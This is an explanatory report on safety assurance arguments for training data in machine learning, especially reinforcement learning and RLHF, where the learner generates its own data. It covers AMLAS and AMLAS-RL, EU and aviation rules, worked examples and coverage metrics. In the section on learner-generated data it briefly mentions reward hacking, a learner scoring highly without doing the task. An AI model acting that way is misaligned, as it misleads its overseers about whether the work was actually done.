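# Arguing that training data is sufficient when the learner generates its own data

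## What assurance frameworks ask of training data

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence have long written these, usually calling them "safety cases", and several safety standards now require one. When the system includes a machine-learning model, the case must also contain an argument about data. Developers train a neural network to recognise stop signs by using labelled pictures instead of writing explicit rules, so the pictures do the job of a specification in ordinary software. If the pictures are poorly suited to the task, the model probably will be too.

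Developers can most easily argue that training data is sufficient when they collect, examine and correct it before training starts. Much of machine learning no longer works that way. A robot that learns by trial and error, a program that learns a game by playing against itself and a language model that learns from scores on its own answers all produce a large part of their training data during training, and that data depends on what they have already learned. Developers of such systems still have to argue that the data was sufficient, using frameworks most of which were written for data sets completed before training.

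### Where data enters the argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out one of the most detailed methods for building these arguments. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims that developers fill in with details of their system. The completed patterns together make up the safety case. The stages are iterative, so a failure during verification can send the team back to the data or the requirements.

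The top claim in the data stage is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the method, supports this claim with two others that are easy to confuse. The first is that the written data requirements are adequate, so that data meeting them makes it possible to develop a safe enough model. The second is that the actual data meets those requirements. A team can fail on the first by leaving fog out of its requirements, or on the second by requiring fog but having no images of it.

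The method calls for three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. Verification data is used only after the development team considers a model fit for release. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather it to look for realistic ways of breaking the model, especially combinations of hard conditions that ordinary collection would miss, such as a car driving with high beams through fog, on ice, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. They also insist on hiding this set from the developers, who could otherwise add any failing example to the training set and find a model that handles it, which might not fix the wider class of failure.

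### Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate

The requirements fall under four headings, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson define as follows in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, a page of the York guidance.

Data is relevant to the extent that it matches the behaviour developers want in the operating domain (the conditions in which the system must work). For example, a data set containing only German road signs is not relevant to a car for UK roads.

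Completeness concerns how samples are spread across the possible inputs, and whether suitable distributions and combinations of features are present. For example, the type of animal in a set of photographs may correlate with the background. If every wolf stands on snow, a model can score well by detecting snow, and the set lacks the pictures (wolves on grass, dogs on snow) that would expose the mistake.

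Balance concerns how features are distributed in the data set. In classification, this mainly means the number of samples in each class. Accuracy covers measurement and similar issues: sensor error, wrong labels, faults in the software that collects or preprocesses the data, and poor version control of the data.

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance from completeness by point of view. Balance is an internal property that an analyst can judge by counting rows, without knowing where the system will run. Completeness is external and makes sense only relative to a description of the operating domain. For example, a dataset with a thousand photographs of each UK road sign, all taken at noon in July, would be balanced across signs but badly incomplete.

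The worked example of Paterson and colleagues, a camera system that detects road signs, shows how demanding completeness can become. They list six features that may degrade detection: rain, fog and glare, with four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, with three each. Their completeness requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before excluding impossible ones, and each class of sign needs its own samples. They concede that the number of combinations becomes hard to manage in an open world.

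The example also describes how the team repaired the data. The pictures came from Germany, so the team had to find and remove signs that UK roads do not have. They merged the scarce warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife into one class, discarded some of the plentiful speed-limit signs, and added synthetic images because heavy rain was under-represented. These repairs are all edits to a stored collection. They work because the collection changes only when the team edits it, and the signs along a road do not change when the classifier improves.

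Hawkins and colleagues cite a real case of such a gap in a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. The model was for patients of both sexes, but male patients made up 93.6% of its training data. Counting the patients of each sex to check a balance requirement would have revealed the problem.

### Data that the learner makes

The 2021 guidance focuses primarily on off-line supervised learning, in which developers fit a model to a fixed set of labelled examples before release. Hawkins and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "may also benefit" from the guidance, particularly on safety requirements and data management. The mention of data management is surprising because reinforcement learning disturbs that stage most. A team that includes Hawkins has since adapted the method as AMLAS-RL. The 2025 version keeps the focus on supervised learning and places large language models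 outside its main focus. A companion page, the University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, acknowledges that an algorithm may train by operating the real system or by running in a simulator. It also warns of reward hacking, in which a learner finds a way to collect a high score without doing the task. The page's objective is still data that represents the operating environment and sufficiently covers all operating scenarios.

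A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital can illustrate the vocabulary. Every trip starts at a junction, where the robot can turn left into a short corridor with a glass door or right into a longer one past the kitchen. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, which here is just its position. Turning left, turning right and driving forward are actions. The robot receives a reward, a number that is higher the sooner the medicines arrive. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. One recorded trip is a rollout. Rollouts are on-policy data only if they come from the current version of the policy, rather than from last week's version or a human driving the robot by remote control.

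Now let every trip consist of two steps, a turn at the junction and a drive down the chosen corridor. An untrained policy turns left half the time. In 100 rollouts, which make 200 recorded steps, each of the four possible combinations of state and action turns up about 50 times, a share of 0.25. After some training the policy favours the quicker route and turns left in 95% of trips. In the next 100 rollouts the robot drives past the kitchen about five times, and that combination's share drops to 0.025. These shares form the occupancy distribution, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. For a policy π and rollouts of H steps, it is

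d_π(s, a) = (1/H) · Σ Pr(the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t, when it follows π), summed over t = 1, …, H.

Nobody decided to cut the data on the kitchen corridor by nine-tenths. It happened because the robot got better at its job.

Learners generate their own data in four main ways. In exploration, the robot tries actions, including some its policy does not yet favour, and trains on the recorded results. In self-play, a learner plays a game against current or past copies of itself, so training produces both the opponents and the moves.

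Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for tuning language models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes answers to a list of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The state here is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is a whole answer.

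The fourth way is synthetic self-training, in which developers take text or solutions that a model has written, usually filter them, and add them to the training data for the same model or its successor. Between rounds, this leaves a stored data set that someone could examine. The other three ways may not produce one until training is under way.

### Three difficulties for the data argument

In the York method, a team writes data requirements, generates the data, validates it and then trains the model. Reinforcement learning generates the data during training, so there is no data set to validate when validation should happen. Before training, developers can inspect the simulator, the range of starting positions, the reward, the list of prompts and perhaps a pool of opponents, but not the data these will produce. After training, an analyst can in principle count everything in the log, but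 by then the model already exists. The log also mixes rollouts from every version of the policy, many of which behaved nothing like the final one. The team cannot fix the log the way the road-sign developers fixed their images, because adding rollouts in heavy rain would change the policy, and the changed policy would have produced different rollouts from that point on.

The distribution's dependence on the learner would cause problems even if developers could read the log in advance. After training, 2.5% of the hospital robot's recorded steps are in the kitchen corridor, and whether that is enough depends on the operating domain. If someone locks the glass door every Sunday, the robot will spend its Sundays in the corridor where it has trained least, and the data will be incomplete where it matters. The data also becomes less balanced as the robot gets better at its task. Its relevance shifts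 during training, because early rollouts show a clumsy robot in situations the finished one may never enter, while the situations it will enter depend on a policy that does not exist yet. In RLHF, accuracy suffers too, because most of the scores come from applying a reward model to answers that no person has read, and those answers may drift away from the kind on which people trained it.

Lastly, the samples are not independent. Most of the statistical methods that engineers use to turn a test result into a confidence statement assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive readings from a single trip violate this assumption because the robot is in nearly the same place a tenth of a second later. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by calculating an effective sample size. If n samples come in groups of m, and samples within a group have correlation ρ, they are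 equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent samples for estimating an average. For example, ten trips of 100 readings each give 1,000 samples, which are equivalent to about 20 independent samples if ρ = 0.5.

Trips also depend on one another, because earlier trips shape the policy that guides later ones, and the correction does not help with this. The size of the log is therefore a poor guide to what it contains. If a meal trolley happens to block the kitchen corridor the first few times the robot turns right, training may push the policy away from that corridor, and ten thousand more trips will then add almost no data about it.

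### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems that are close to the York properties but not identical. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives these provisions as consolidated to 27 July 2026. The data that developers use for training, validation and testing must be relevant and representative enough. As far as possible, it must also contain no errors and be complete for the purpose the system is meant to serve. Its statistical properties must be appropriate too. Relevance and completeness appear by name, accuracy appears as freedom from errors, and balance is at most implied. The article does not define these terms as Ashmore and colleagues do, so a developer who has shown completeness in the York sense has a good argument that the data are complete in the legal sense, but no guarantee.

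Article 10 contains no provision written for data that a learner generates during training. The closest is a duty to examine data sets for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That describes the hospital robot's situation fairly well, but the duty concerns bias, and a corridor with too few visits counts as a bias only if the term is read broadly. Two other provisions may be more useful to developers. One requires them to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and explain how to address them, which a team could do for states that its policy rarely visits. The other allows data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination, so human demonstrations could supply what the rollouts lack.

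The European Commission's *Article 15* explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. This requirement does not cover a policy that trained on its own rollouts for months but stopped learning at release, even though its training was a feedback loop.

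Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

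The requirements will apply indirectly to many robots and to aircraft. The same regulation ends their direct application to machinery and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The regulation also creates a category of "AI systems that learn from their environment", which is used to classify the bodies that will assess conformity and adds no data requirements.

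In a draft guidance paper reported by Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) argued that assurance should shift towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of data, and towards the learning process and its verification. EASA called this approach "learning assurance". It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on sampled data sets would perform adequately on operational data it had never seen. The paper defined supervised learning by its example input-output pairs, and reinforcement learning by the reinforcement of good results and punishment of bad ones.

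Formal rulemaking has so far covered only types of learning that start from a data set. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. The notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace reported that reinforcement learning, generative AI and some other techniques would follow, and that a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The recent work that EASA (2026) listed in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities does not include that second proposal.

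In June, EASA (2026) did release a new edition of its concept paper, a guidance document that feeds into later rules. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and was open for comment until 12 August. The older approach persists in the September paper, which suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how they selected and labelled their data sets. An applicant whose policy was trained in a simulator can answer by describing the training process, but an authority expecting a data sheet may not know what to do with that description.

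Industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. The standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is the work of a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) released a draft for comment in August 2025. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working-group page lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. No notice of publication had appeared by early December. A manufacturer that wants to put a reinforcement-learning component into an aircraft can therefore consult a proposed concept paper, but neither EASA's specifications nor the industry standard is final.

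## Making claims about the process that generates the data

Developers who cannot inspect their training data in advance can still describe the procedure that will produce it and argue that the procedure is good. AMLAS-RL, the version of the York method for reinforcement learning, takes this approach. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six stages and argument patterns of the original method. Developers still set safety requirements first and derive data requirements from them. The main change is that the third stage, data management, no longer delivers any data.

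### Plans instead of data sets

The AMLAS-RL version of the data stage produces three documents instead of the original's three data sets. The training plan specifies which simulator the policy will learn in, how each episode (one run from a starting position to a finish) begins and ends, how the system perceives its state and carries out its actions, and what the developers will record during training. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the policies they train. A separate team writes the verification plan, which is for testing if and when the final policy fails, and the developers have no access to this plan while they build the system.

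A test plan can replace test data with little loss. Once training has stopped, the policy no longer changes, and a team can run as many new trials as its resources allow. If each trial starts from a newly drawn situation, the results are independent draws from one distribution, so the ordinary statistical methods that fail for training rollouts are valid here.

The training plan is a weaker substitute because it specifies the conditions of training but not the data. The claim that the data is sufficient therefore becomes a prediction that training under these conditions will produce sufficient data. Someone has to check this prediction against the training log afterwards.

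### The four properties applied to a plan

Imrie and colleagues argue that the four York properties still apply, and they use a simulator to show how. Accuracy now means that the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics. An error in the simulator does more damage than a mislabeled photograph, which affects only one example. A wrong friction value skews every rollout in the same direction, and further training fits the policy more closely to the mistake.

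Relevance concerns the inputs the policy receives. Simulated sensor readings must resemble those of the deployed system, just as an image data set should come from the camera model the product will use. A team that trains on noiseless range readings and then installs a cheap, noisy sensor has a relevance problem even if its simulated physics is perfect.

Completeness requires the simulator to cover the operating domain adequately. For example, some episodes must actually contain fog; it is not enough that the simulator can produce it. Starting states matter a great deal because they are the part of the occupancy distribution that developers control most directly. Developers can start the hospital robot in the kitchen corridor as often as they like, but from its first move onwards the policy affects where it goes.

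Balance changes the most, because before training there are no samples to count. Imrie and colleagues want the training plan to encourage exploration and to revisit states where appropriate. Episode rules affect balance in ways that are easy to overlook. If every collision ends the episode, the log will contain the moments before collisions but no recoveries. A long time limit lets a poor policy reach states that a competent one would never reach, but it can also fill the log with thousands of steps of a vehicle stuck in a corner. A reviewer also needs to know how the policy explores, for example how much random noise the developers add to its actions and how quickly they reduce it.

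### A delivery vehicle

The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must carry goods to a target position. Its arena contains eight unsafe zones, which may harm the cargo, and one obstacle. The vehicle has 16 range sensors for the target, 16 for the zones and 16 for the obstacle. Its policy takes these 48 readings and returns two wheel speeds. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at every time step.

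The vehicle must meet three safety requirements. It must reach the target with energy left in at least 60% of missions. It must spend no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones, because a hazard study found that about 20 steps in total can put the cargo at substantial risk. It must collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions, because recovering a damaged vehicle would endanger staff.

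Under the training plan, every object takes a uniformly random unoccupied position at the start of each episode. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches the target, hits the obstacle or has driven for 500 steps. The developers train for 500 episodes at first, or at most 250,000 steps. The 500-step limit is twice what the energy supply allows in use, and Imrie and colleagues chose it to support exploration. The longer limit reduces the relevance of the data less than it might seem to, because the 48 readings do not include the remaining energy and so do not distinguish late steps from earlier ones. Without that reading, the policy also cannot learn to hurry when energy is low.

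The example cannot test two of the four properties, accuracy and relevance, because Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan a follow-up with a physical robot, where they would have to argue for both.

After training, the developers ran 1,000 internal trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starts and 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour. Imrie and colleagues report these results:

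| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Collided with obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

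They judge that the internal results satisfy all three requirements and that the random-start verification confirms this. But they conclude from the trials near the obstacle that the vehicle fails on success rate and on time in unsafe zones, and they advise the team to return to the data stage and reconsider all three plans.

The paper contains no confidence intervals, so the calculations that follow are additions to it. For n independent trials with an observed success rate p, a one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is approximately

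p − 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.602 − 0.025, or about 57.7%, so the internal test does not establish a success rate of 60%. That would have required about 626 successes. The result near the obstacle, which corresponds to 144 successes in 250 trials, does not establish a shortfall either, because a policy with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do that badly or worse nearly a quarter of the time. On this requirement, the two results are compatible with a vehicle whose success rate is the same everywhere and slightly above or below the limit.

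The evidence for the collision requirement is stronger. The reported 7.56% is not a whole number of trials in 1,000, but about 76 collisions would give an upper bound near 8.9%, which is under the limit. For starts near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 trials give an upper bound slightly above 10%, so the evidence there is not quite sufficient.

Time in unsafe zones must be assessed differently because the 20-step limit applies to each mission, while the table gives averages. If four missions in five avoided the zones and the fifth spent 80 steps inside, the average would be 16, even though a fifth of missions spent four times the limit there. The internal average of 15.94 is therefore no evidence that every mission complied. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle does prove a violation, since an average can exceed 20 only if at least one mission does. This is the only definite failure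 in the results. The paper does not explain why starting near the obstacle should lengthen the time spent in the zones, which are separate from it.

The plans also do not target one kind of failure, running out of energy. In the internal test, 60.2% of trials ended at the target and about 7.6% in a collision, so the remaining 32% must have ended this way. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 energy units on average, so many of the vehicles that ran out were probably circling or stuck. Extra trials near the obstacle are an indirect way to find out why.

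The verification team's probability model reduces each moment to four quantities: the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and from the unsafe zones. The team uses the 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between these simplified states, and PRISM, a model-checking program, calculates the chance of each outcome from them. The calculation is rigorous, but its inputs are estimates. If the 60.4% had come directly from 5,000 trials, its lower bound would be 59.3%, still short of the requirement. Confirming a 60% rate from an observed 60.4% would take around 40,000 trials.

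Some of the published formulas contradict the text. The model-checking formulas swap the labels for arrival and collision, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The intended meaning is clear, and neither error matters much in an illustration. They would matter more in a real safety case, because the plans take the place of the data and a reviewer has little else to examine before training.

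### How much training began near the obstacle

Even uniformly random placement may not have given the policy any practice in the situation that the verification team chose. That depends on the size of the arena, which the paper does not state. But the setting matches a task in Safety-Gymnasium, the open-source collection of simulated robot tasks that Imrie and colleagues used. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 of that task has eight hazards and one vase, and its reward for progress has the same formula as the paper's. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, objects at this level lie within 1.5 units of the centre along each axis, a square with an area of 9 square units.

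The following geometric calculation is also not in the paper. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 units from the obstacle has an area of π(0.3² − 0.2²), or about 0.157, which is 1.7% of the arena. The share falls to about 1.6% after accounting for obstacles near the edge, whose rings lie partly outside the arena. About eight of 500 training episodes would have started in the ring.

Even eight may be too many. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page describes a "keepout" distance for each object, which the simulator uses to reject random positions that are too close together. The default settings in *engine.py* from Safety Gym, this software's predecessor, reserve 0.4 units around the robot and 0.15 around a vase. If Imrie and colleagues used similar distances, no training episode began within 0.3 units of the obstacle.

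The policy will have driven past the obstacle in other episodes, so the region was not entirely new to it. But it arrived there on a course it had chosen, whereas a verification trial can start with the vehicle facing the obstacle. The developers could easily have covered this case by starting 50 episodes, a tenth of the total, close to the obstacle. They needed a completeness requirement that named the region to know that they should do this. "Uniformly random" doesn't specify which regions need more coverage, and it spreads the episodes thinly.

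### The reward arrives a stage late

Imrie and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the order of their stages. The training plan belongs to stage 3, but the team designs the reward in stage 4, and the reward influences which states the policy explores. The reward therefore affects the data properties that the team has already argued for. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

The vehicle's reward suggests how strong the effect could be. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the target, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. If progress earns one point per unit of distance, the default in Safety Gym, a whole journey earns at most 4.2 points, because the arena's diagonal is 4.2 units long. The penalty for one collision is more than twice that. A policy trained with this reward is likely to learn early to stay far from the obstacle,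 and from then on it collects little data near it. With a collision penalty of 1, the same training plan could have produced a very different log.

AMLAS-RL also allows developers to train several candidate policies with different rewards and keep the best. Each candidate generates its own data under the same training plan, and a single argument about that plan has to cover all of them.

One remedy would be to treat the stage 3 argument as provisional and complete it after training, when the team can compare the log of the chosen policy with the data requirements. This only works if the log contains the right quantities. The vehicle's training plan records total reward, arrivals and their timing, collisions and time spent in unsafe zones. The team could use these numbers to tell whether the policy is improving, but not whether the data from near the obstacle was sufficient, because they don't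 include how often the vehicle came near the obstacle without hitting it.

### Rewards as requirements, and other approaches

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B) instead classifies the reward under requirements, on the grounds that the reward expresses the desired performance. This guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, lists objectives and suggests ways to meet them, and the 2022 edition added advice on reinforcement learning. A reviewer who took this approach to the delivery vehicle would compare its reward with the safety requirements before training, and would find that nothing in the reward changes at the twentieth step in an unsafe zone.

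Under the guidance's objectives on data, developers should put the training environment under configuration management, as they would a data set, to protect it from accidental or unauthorised changes. They should also make sure that the learner explores the combined space of states and actions appropriately, which the working group behind the guidance calls "a notable challenge". When rewards are partly random, the learner must try the same action in the same state several times. The group also distinguishes two faults that look alike to an observer. The training environment is at fault if the simulator gives the wrong reward, but the requirement is at fault if the simulator gives exactly the reward that the developers specified and this leads to unwanted behaviour.

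The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests training a policy in one simulator and evaluating it in another, so that it cannot pass by exploiting a flaw in the first. AMLAS-RL keeps its verification plan secret but lets both teams use the same simulator, so a flaw in that simulator would go unnoticed. The Club's working group concedes that a second simulator is likely to be expensive and that comparing results between the two may be hard. It also says that its objectives rest more on theory than on practical experience, and that further work on reinforcement learning would help.

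*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) likewise settles the reward before training starts. The process, which the US Army funded, has seven steps: requirements; the algorithm and simulator; reward and cost functions, with safety requirements; training; evaluation; comparison and qualification of the trained policies; and integration into the system. No step is devoted to data. The team finds gaps in the training experience by analysing the hazards of the finished policy, then fixes them by changing the training conditions.

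In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied the hazard analysis to a simulated delivery drone. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and disturbed each part separately. The policy, trained for 20 million steps, succeeded in all 20 episodes of the obstacle test without wind. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that training had contained too little disturbance, and added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles, which the drone had done even in still air.

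The 2026 paper omits the results of this retraining, but the 2025 presentation reports that success rose from 55% to 95% with wind in the training. If the retest also used 20 episodes, successes rose from 11 to 19, which is unlikely to be chance. The true success rate after retraining is much less certain, since 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a rate as low as 78%. The drone example shows that a team can repair generated data by changing the training conditions and retraining, much as the road-sign developers added synthetic rain.

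The drone example also shows why Hawkins and colleagues hide verification data from developers. Once developers use the test's wind levels as training stages, success at those levels is weak evidence that the drone can handle gusts or a crosswind between two trees. The same problem would arise if the delivery vehicle's developers learned of the trials near the obstacle and added such starts to the training plan. The verification team would then have to find a new weak spot.

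Senczyszyn and colleagues also describe shrinking the operating domain as an alternative to collecting more data. Before any retraining, they judge the drone safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and among obstacles that do not vary in size. This is a sensible kind of claim, but the wind limit rests on a 95% success rate from a very small test. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every hazard and that the analysis assumes a faithful simulator.

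*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) sets four levels of proof, depending on what could go wrong. At the lowest level, the applicant only has to declare that the training environment fairly represents the real one. At the second, the applicant must prove a good degree of similarity. At the third, the applicant must also identify, represent and test the main sources of uncertainty. At the highest, training must take place in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulation, and the applicant must cover all possible ranges of uncertainty and disturbance. Nobody could demonstrate such coverage in an open world, so in practice the requirement would probably act as a ban or be negotiated.

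Ribeiro and colleagues point out that retraining may redefine the weights of a policy instead of simply extending it, so their rule on updates requires a new certification after retraining at the top two levels. This is awkward for AMLAS-RL. If a team goes back to stage 3, changes the starting positions and trains again, it can reuse the plans and the simulator but not the old trial results, so it has to gather the evidence about behaviour again.

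An earlier paper, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), considers systems that keep learning in operation, for which no data set is ever final. It bases its safety argument on four claims about the running system rather than on claims about training data. These are that the system's current configuration is safe, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, that it can move safely into a fail-safe state when it cannot change safely, and that the fail-safe state is itself safe. The paper addresses training data only indirectly, by suggesting that such a system could learn in a simulated environment where its mistakes harm nobody. It warns against limiting what the system may try there, because a learner that never does anything wrong may not find out what safe behaviour is.

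This could reduce how much the data argument has to prove, because a delivery vehicle that reliably stops whenever it is in trouble needs less proof that its training covered the whole arena. But Bragg and Habli treat the evidence for their four claims as outside the paper's scope, and the fail-safe claims depend on warning signs that appear before an accident. A vehicle stranded in an unsafe zone would also keep exposing its cargo while it stood there, so its designers would first have to decide where it is safe to stop.

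## Measuring what the data covers

The delivery vehicle's developers could not check whether training had covered the area around the obstacle, because they had not recorded how often the vehicle went there. Even with a better log, they would have needed a measure to judge it by. Researchers call such measures "coverage", but they use the word in three ways. It can mean how much of the operating domain the learner visited. It can also mean how well the data represents what a target policy will do, where the target is usually a policy that developers hope to deploy. For language models, it often means whether the model gives good responses enough probability for sampling to produce them.

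The same log can have good or poor coverage, depending on how we measure it. If 20 of the hospital robot's 10,000 trips went past the kitchen, the robot has visited every part of its small operating domain, but it has little data for Sundays, when someone locks the glass door and the robot has to take the kitchen route.

### What the learner visited

A visit count is the number of times a state, or a combination of state and action, appears in the log. An analyst can report the smallest count, or the share of combinations that reach some minimum. This is enough for the hospital robot, which has only four combinations. The delivery vehicle takes in 48 sensor readings and almost never gets the same 48 twice, so nearly every count would be one or zero. The analyst therefore has to group similar states before counting.

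Grid occupancy measures coverage by dividing the state space into cells and reporting the percentage visited at least once. Dividing each of the vehicle's 48 sensor readings into ten would give 10⁴⁸ cells, which is far too many. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) uses t-SNE to arrange the states on a flat map, with similar states close together, and lays the grid over the map. Kusari tested this on Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and compared ordinary training with a method that picks starting states to fill gaps in coverage. Over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, the method raised coverage by 19.5% and reward by 42.3%. It also started some episodes near the best-scoring starting states, so better coverage may not explain the higher reward.

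The map has weaknesses as a safety metric. Its edges come from the states the learner has visited, so a region far beyond them does not count as missing. t-SNE also lays out each new batch of states from scratch, so a cell may represent different states from one batch to the next. Kusari calls the result "pseudo-coverage" because a higher percentage is better but 100% does not mean coverage is complete.

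State entropy measures how evenly the learner spreads its visits. If d(s) is the share of recorded steps in state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ d(s) · ln d(s), summed over all states.

Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of states. The same formula works for combinations of state and action. The untrained hospital robot spends a quarter of its steps on each of four combinations, which gives an effective number of 4. After training, the shares are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and the effective number falls to about 2.4. Entropy is highest when the learner spends equal time everywhere, so a robot could raise its score by spending more time in broom cupboards, but the operating domain rarely requires such even coverage.

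Situation coverage counts the circumstances around a system instead of its sensor readings. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed it in a 2015 University of York report as a criterion for testing autonomous robots. Analysts choose features of the surroundings, list the values each can take, and count how many combinations the tests include. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) applied the idea to a simulated drone that surveys a mine. They chose five features: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks the path, whether a waypoint is near a wall, whether the mine is dark, and whether a person is present. These give 2⁵ = 32 situations. Their program picks situations at random, records which ones it has covered, and checks each flight for collisions and for failure to slow down near people. In total darkness, the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar.

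A team could mark training episodes in the same grid, but the 32 situations are a small selection. Proma and colleagues started from a description of the mine that also includes dust, airflow and methane and yields thousands of combinations. They regard the full space of situations as limitless and say their approach does not settle how much testing is enough.

Combinatorial coverage keeps the numbers manageable by looking at a few features at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the definition. If Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations of t feature values, and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data, then

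t-way coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|.

The road-sign detector's six features have 1,728 full combinations but only 183 pairs of values, and every picture contains 15 pairs, so covering every pair takes far fewer pictures than covering every full combination. But covering every pair can leave most full combinations untried. In the drone's grid, six well-chosen flights could include all 40 pairs of values and still miss 26 of the 32 situations. A combination also counts as covered after it appears once, which may be too little to learn from.

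A variant called set difference combinatorial coverage measures the share of combinations in one data set, such as records from real operation, that are missing from another, such as the training log. A score of 0 means that training included every combination seen in operation, and 1 means that it included none. The measure suits data that changes during training, because a team can recalculate it for each new version of the policy without listing every valid combination.

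### Whether these metrics predict success or failure

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested one visit-based metric, first-visit coverage, in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. They used a small language model that does household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, in a text-based simulation. First-visit coverage is the share of steps in a rollout that lead to an observation new to that rollout. A model that keeps opening and closing the same drawer scores close to zero.

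The researchers took 246 pairs of failed rollouts, each with one higher-coverage and one lower-coverage member, and let the model continue from step 50 for another 25 steps. It then succeeded in 11 of the higher-coverage rollouts (4.47%) and 8 of the lower-coverage ones (3.25%). The difference is not statistically significant, so it gives no reason to treat high coverage as a sign of progress. A model can inspect every room and still end up in the wrong one with the wrong object. With so few successes in either group, however, the test could have missed a modest effect.

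Low coverage is more informative. Yang and colleagues prove that a rollout must have failed if it contains fewer distinct observations than every successful rollout of the same length. They also find the metric useful as a training signal when every attempt at a task fails and the ordinary reward cannot rank the attempts.

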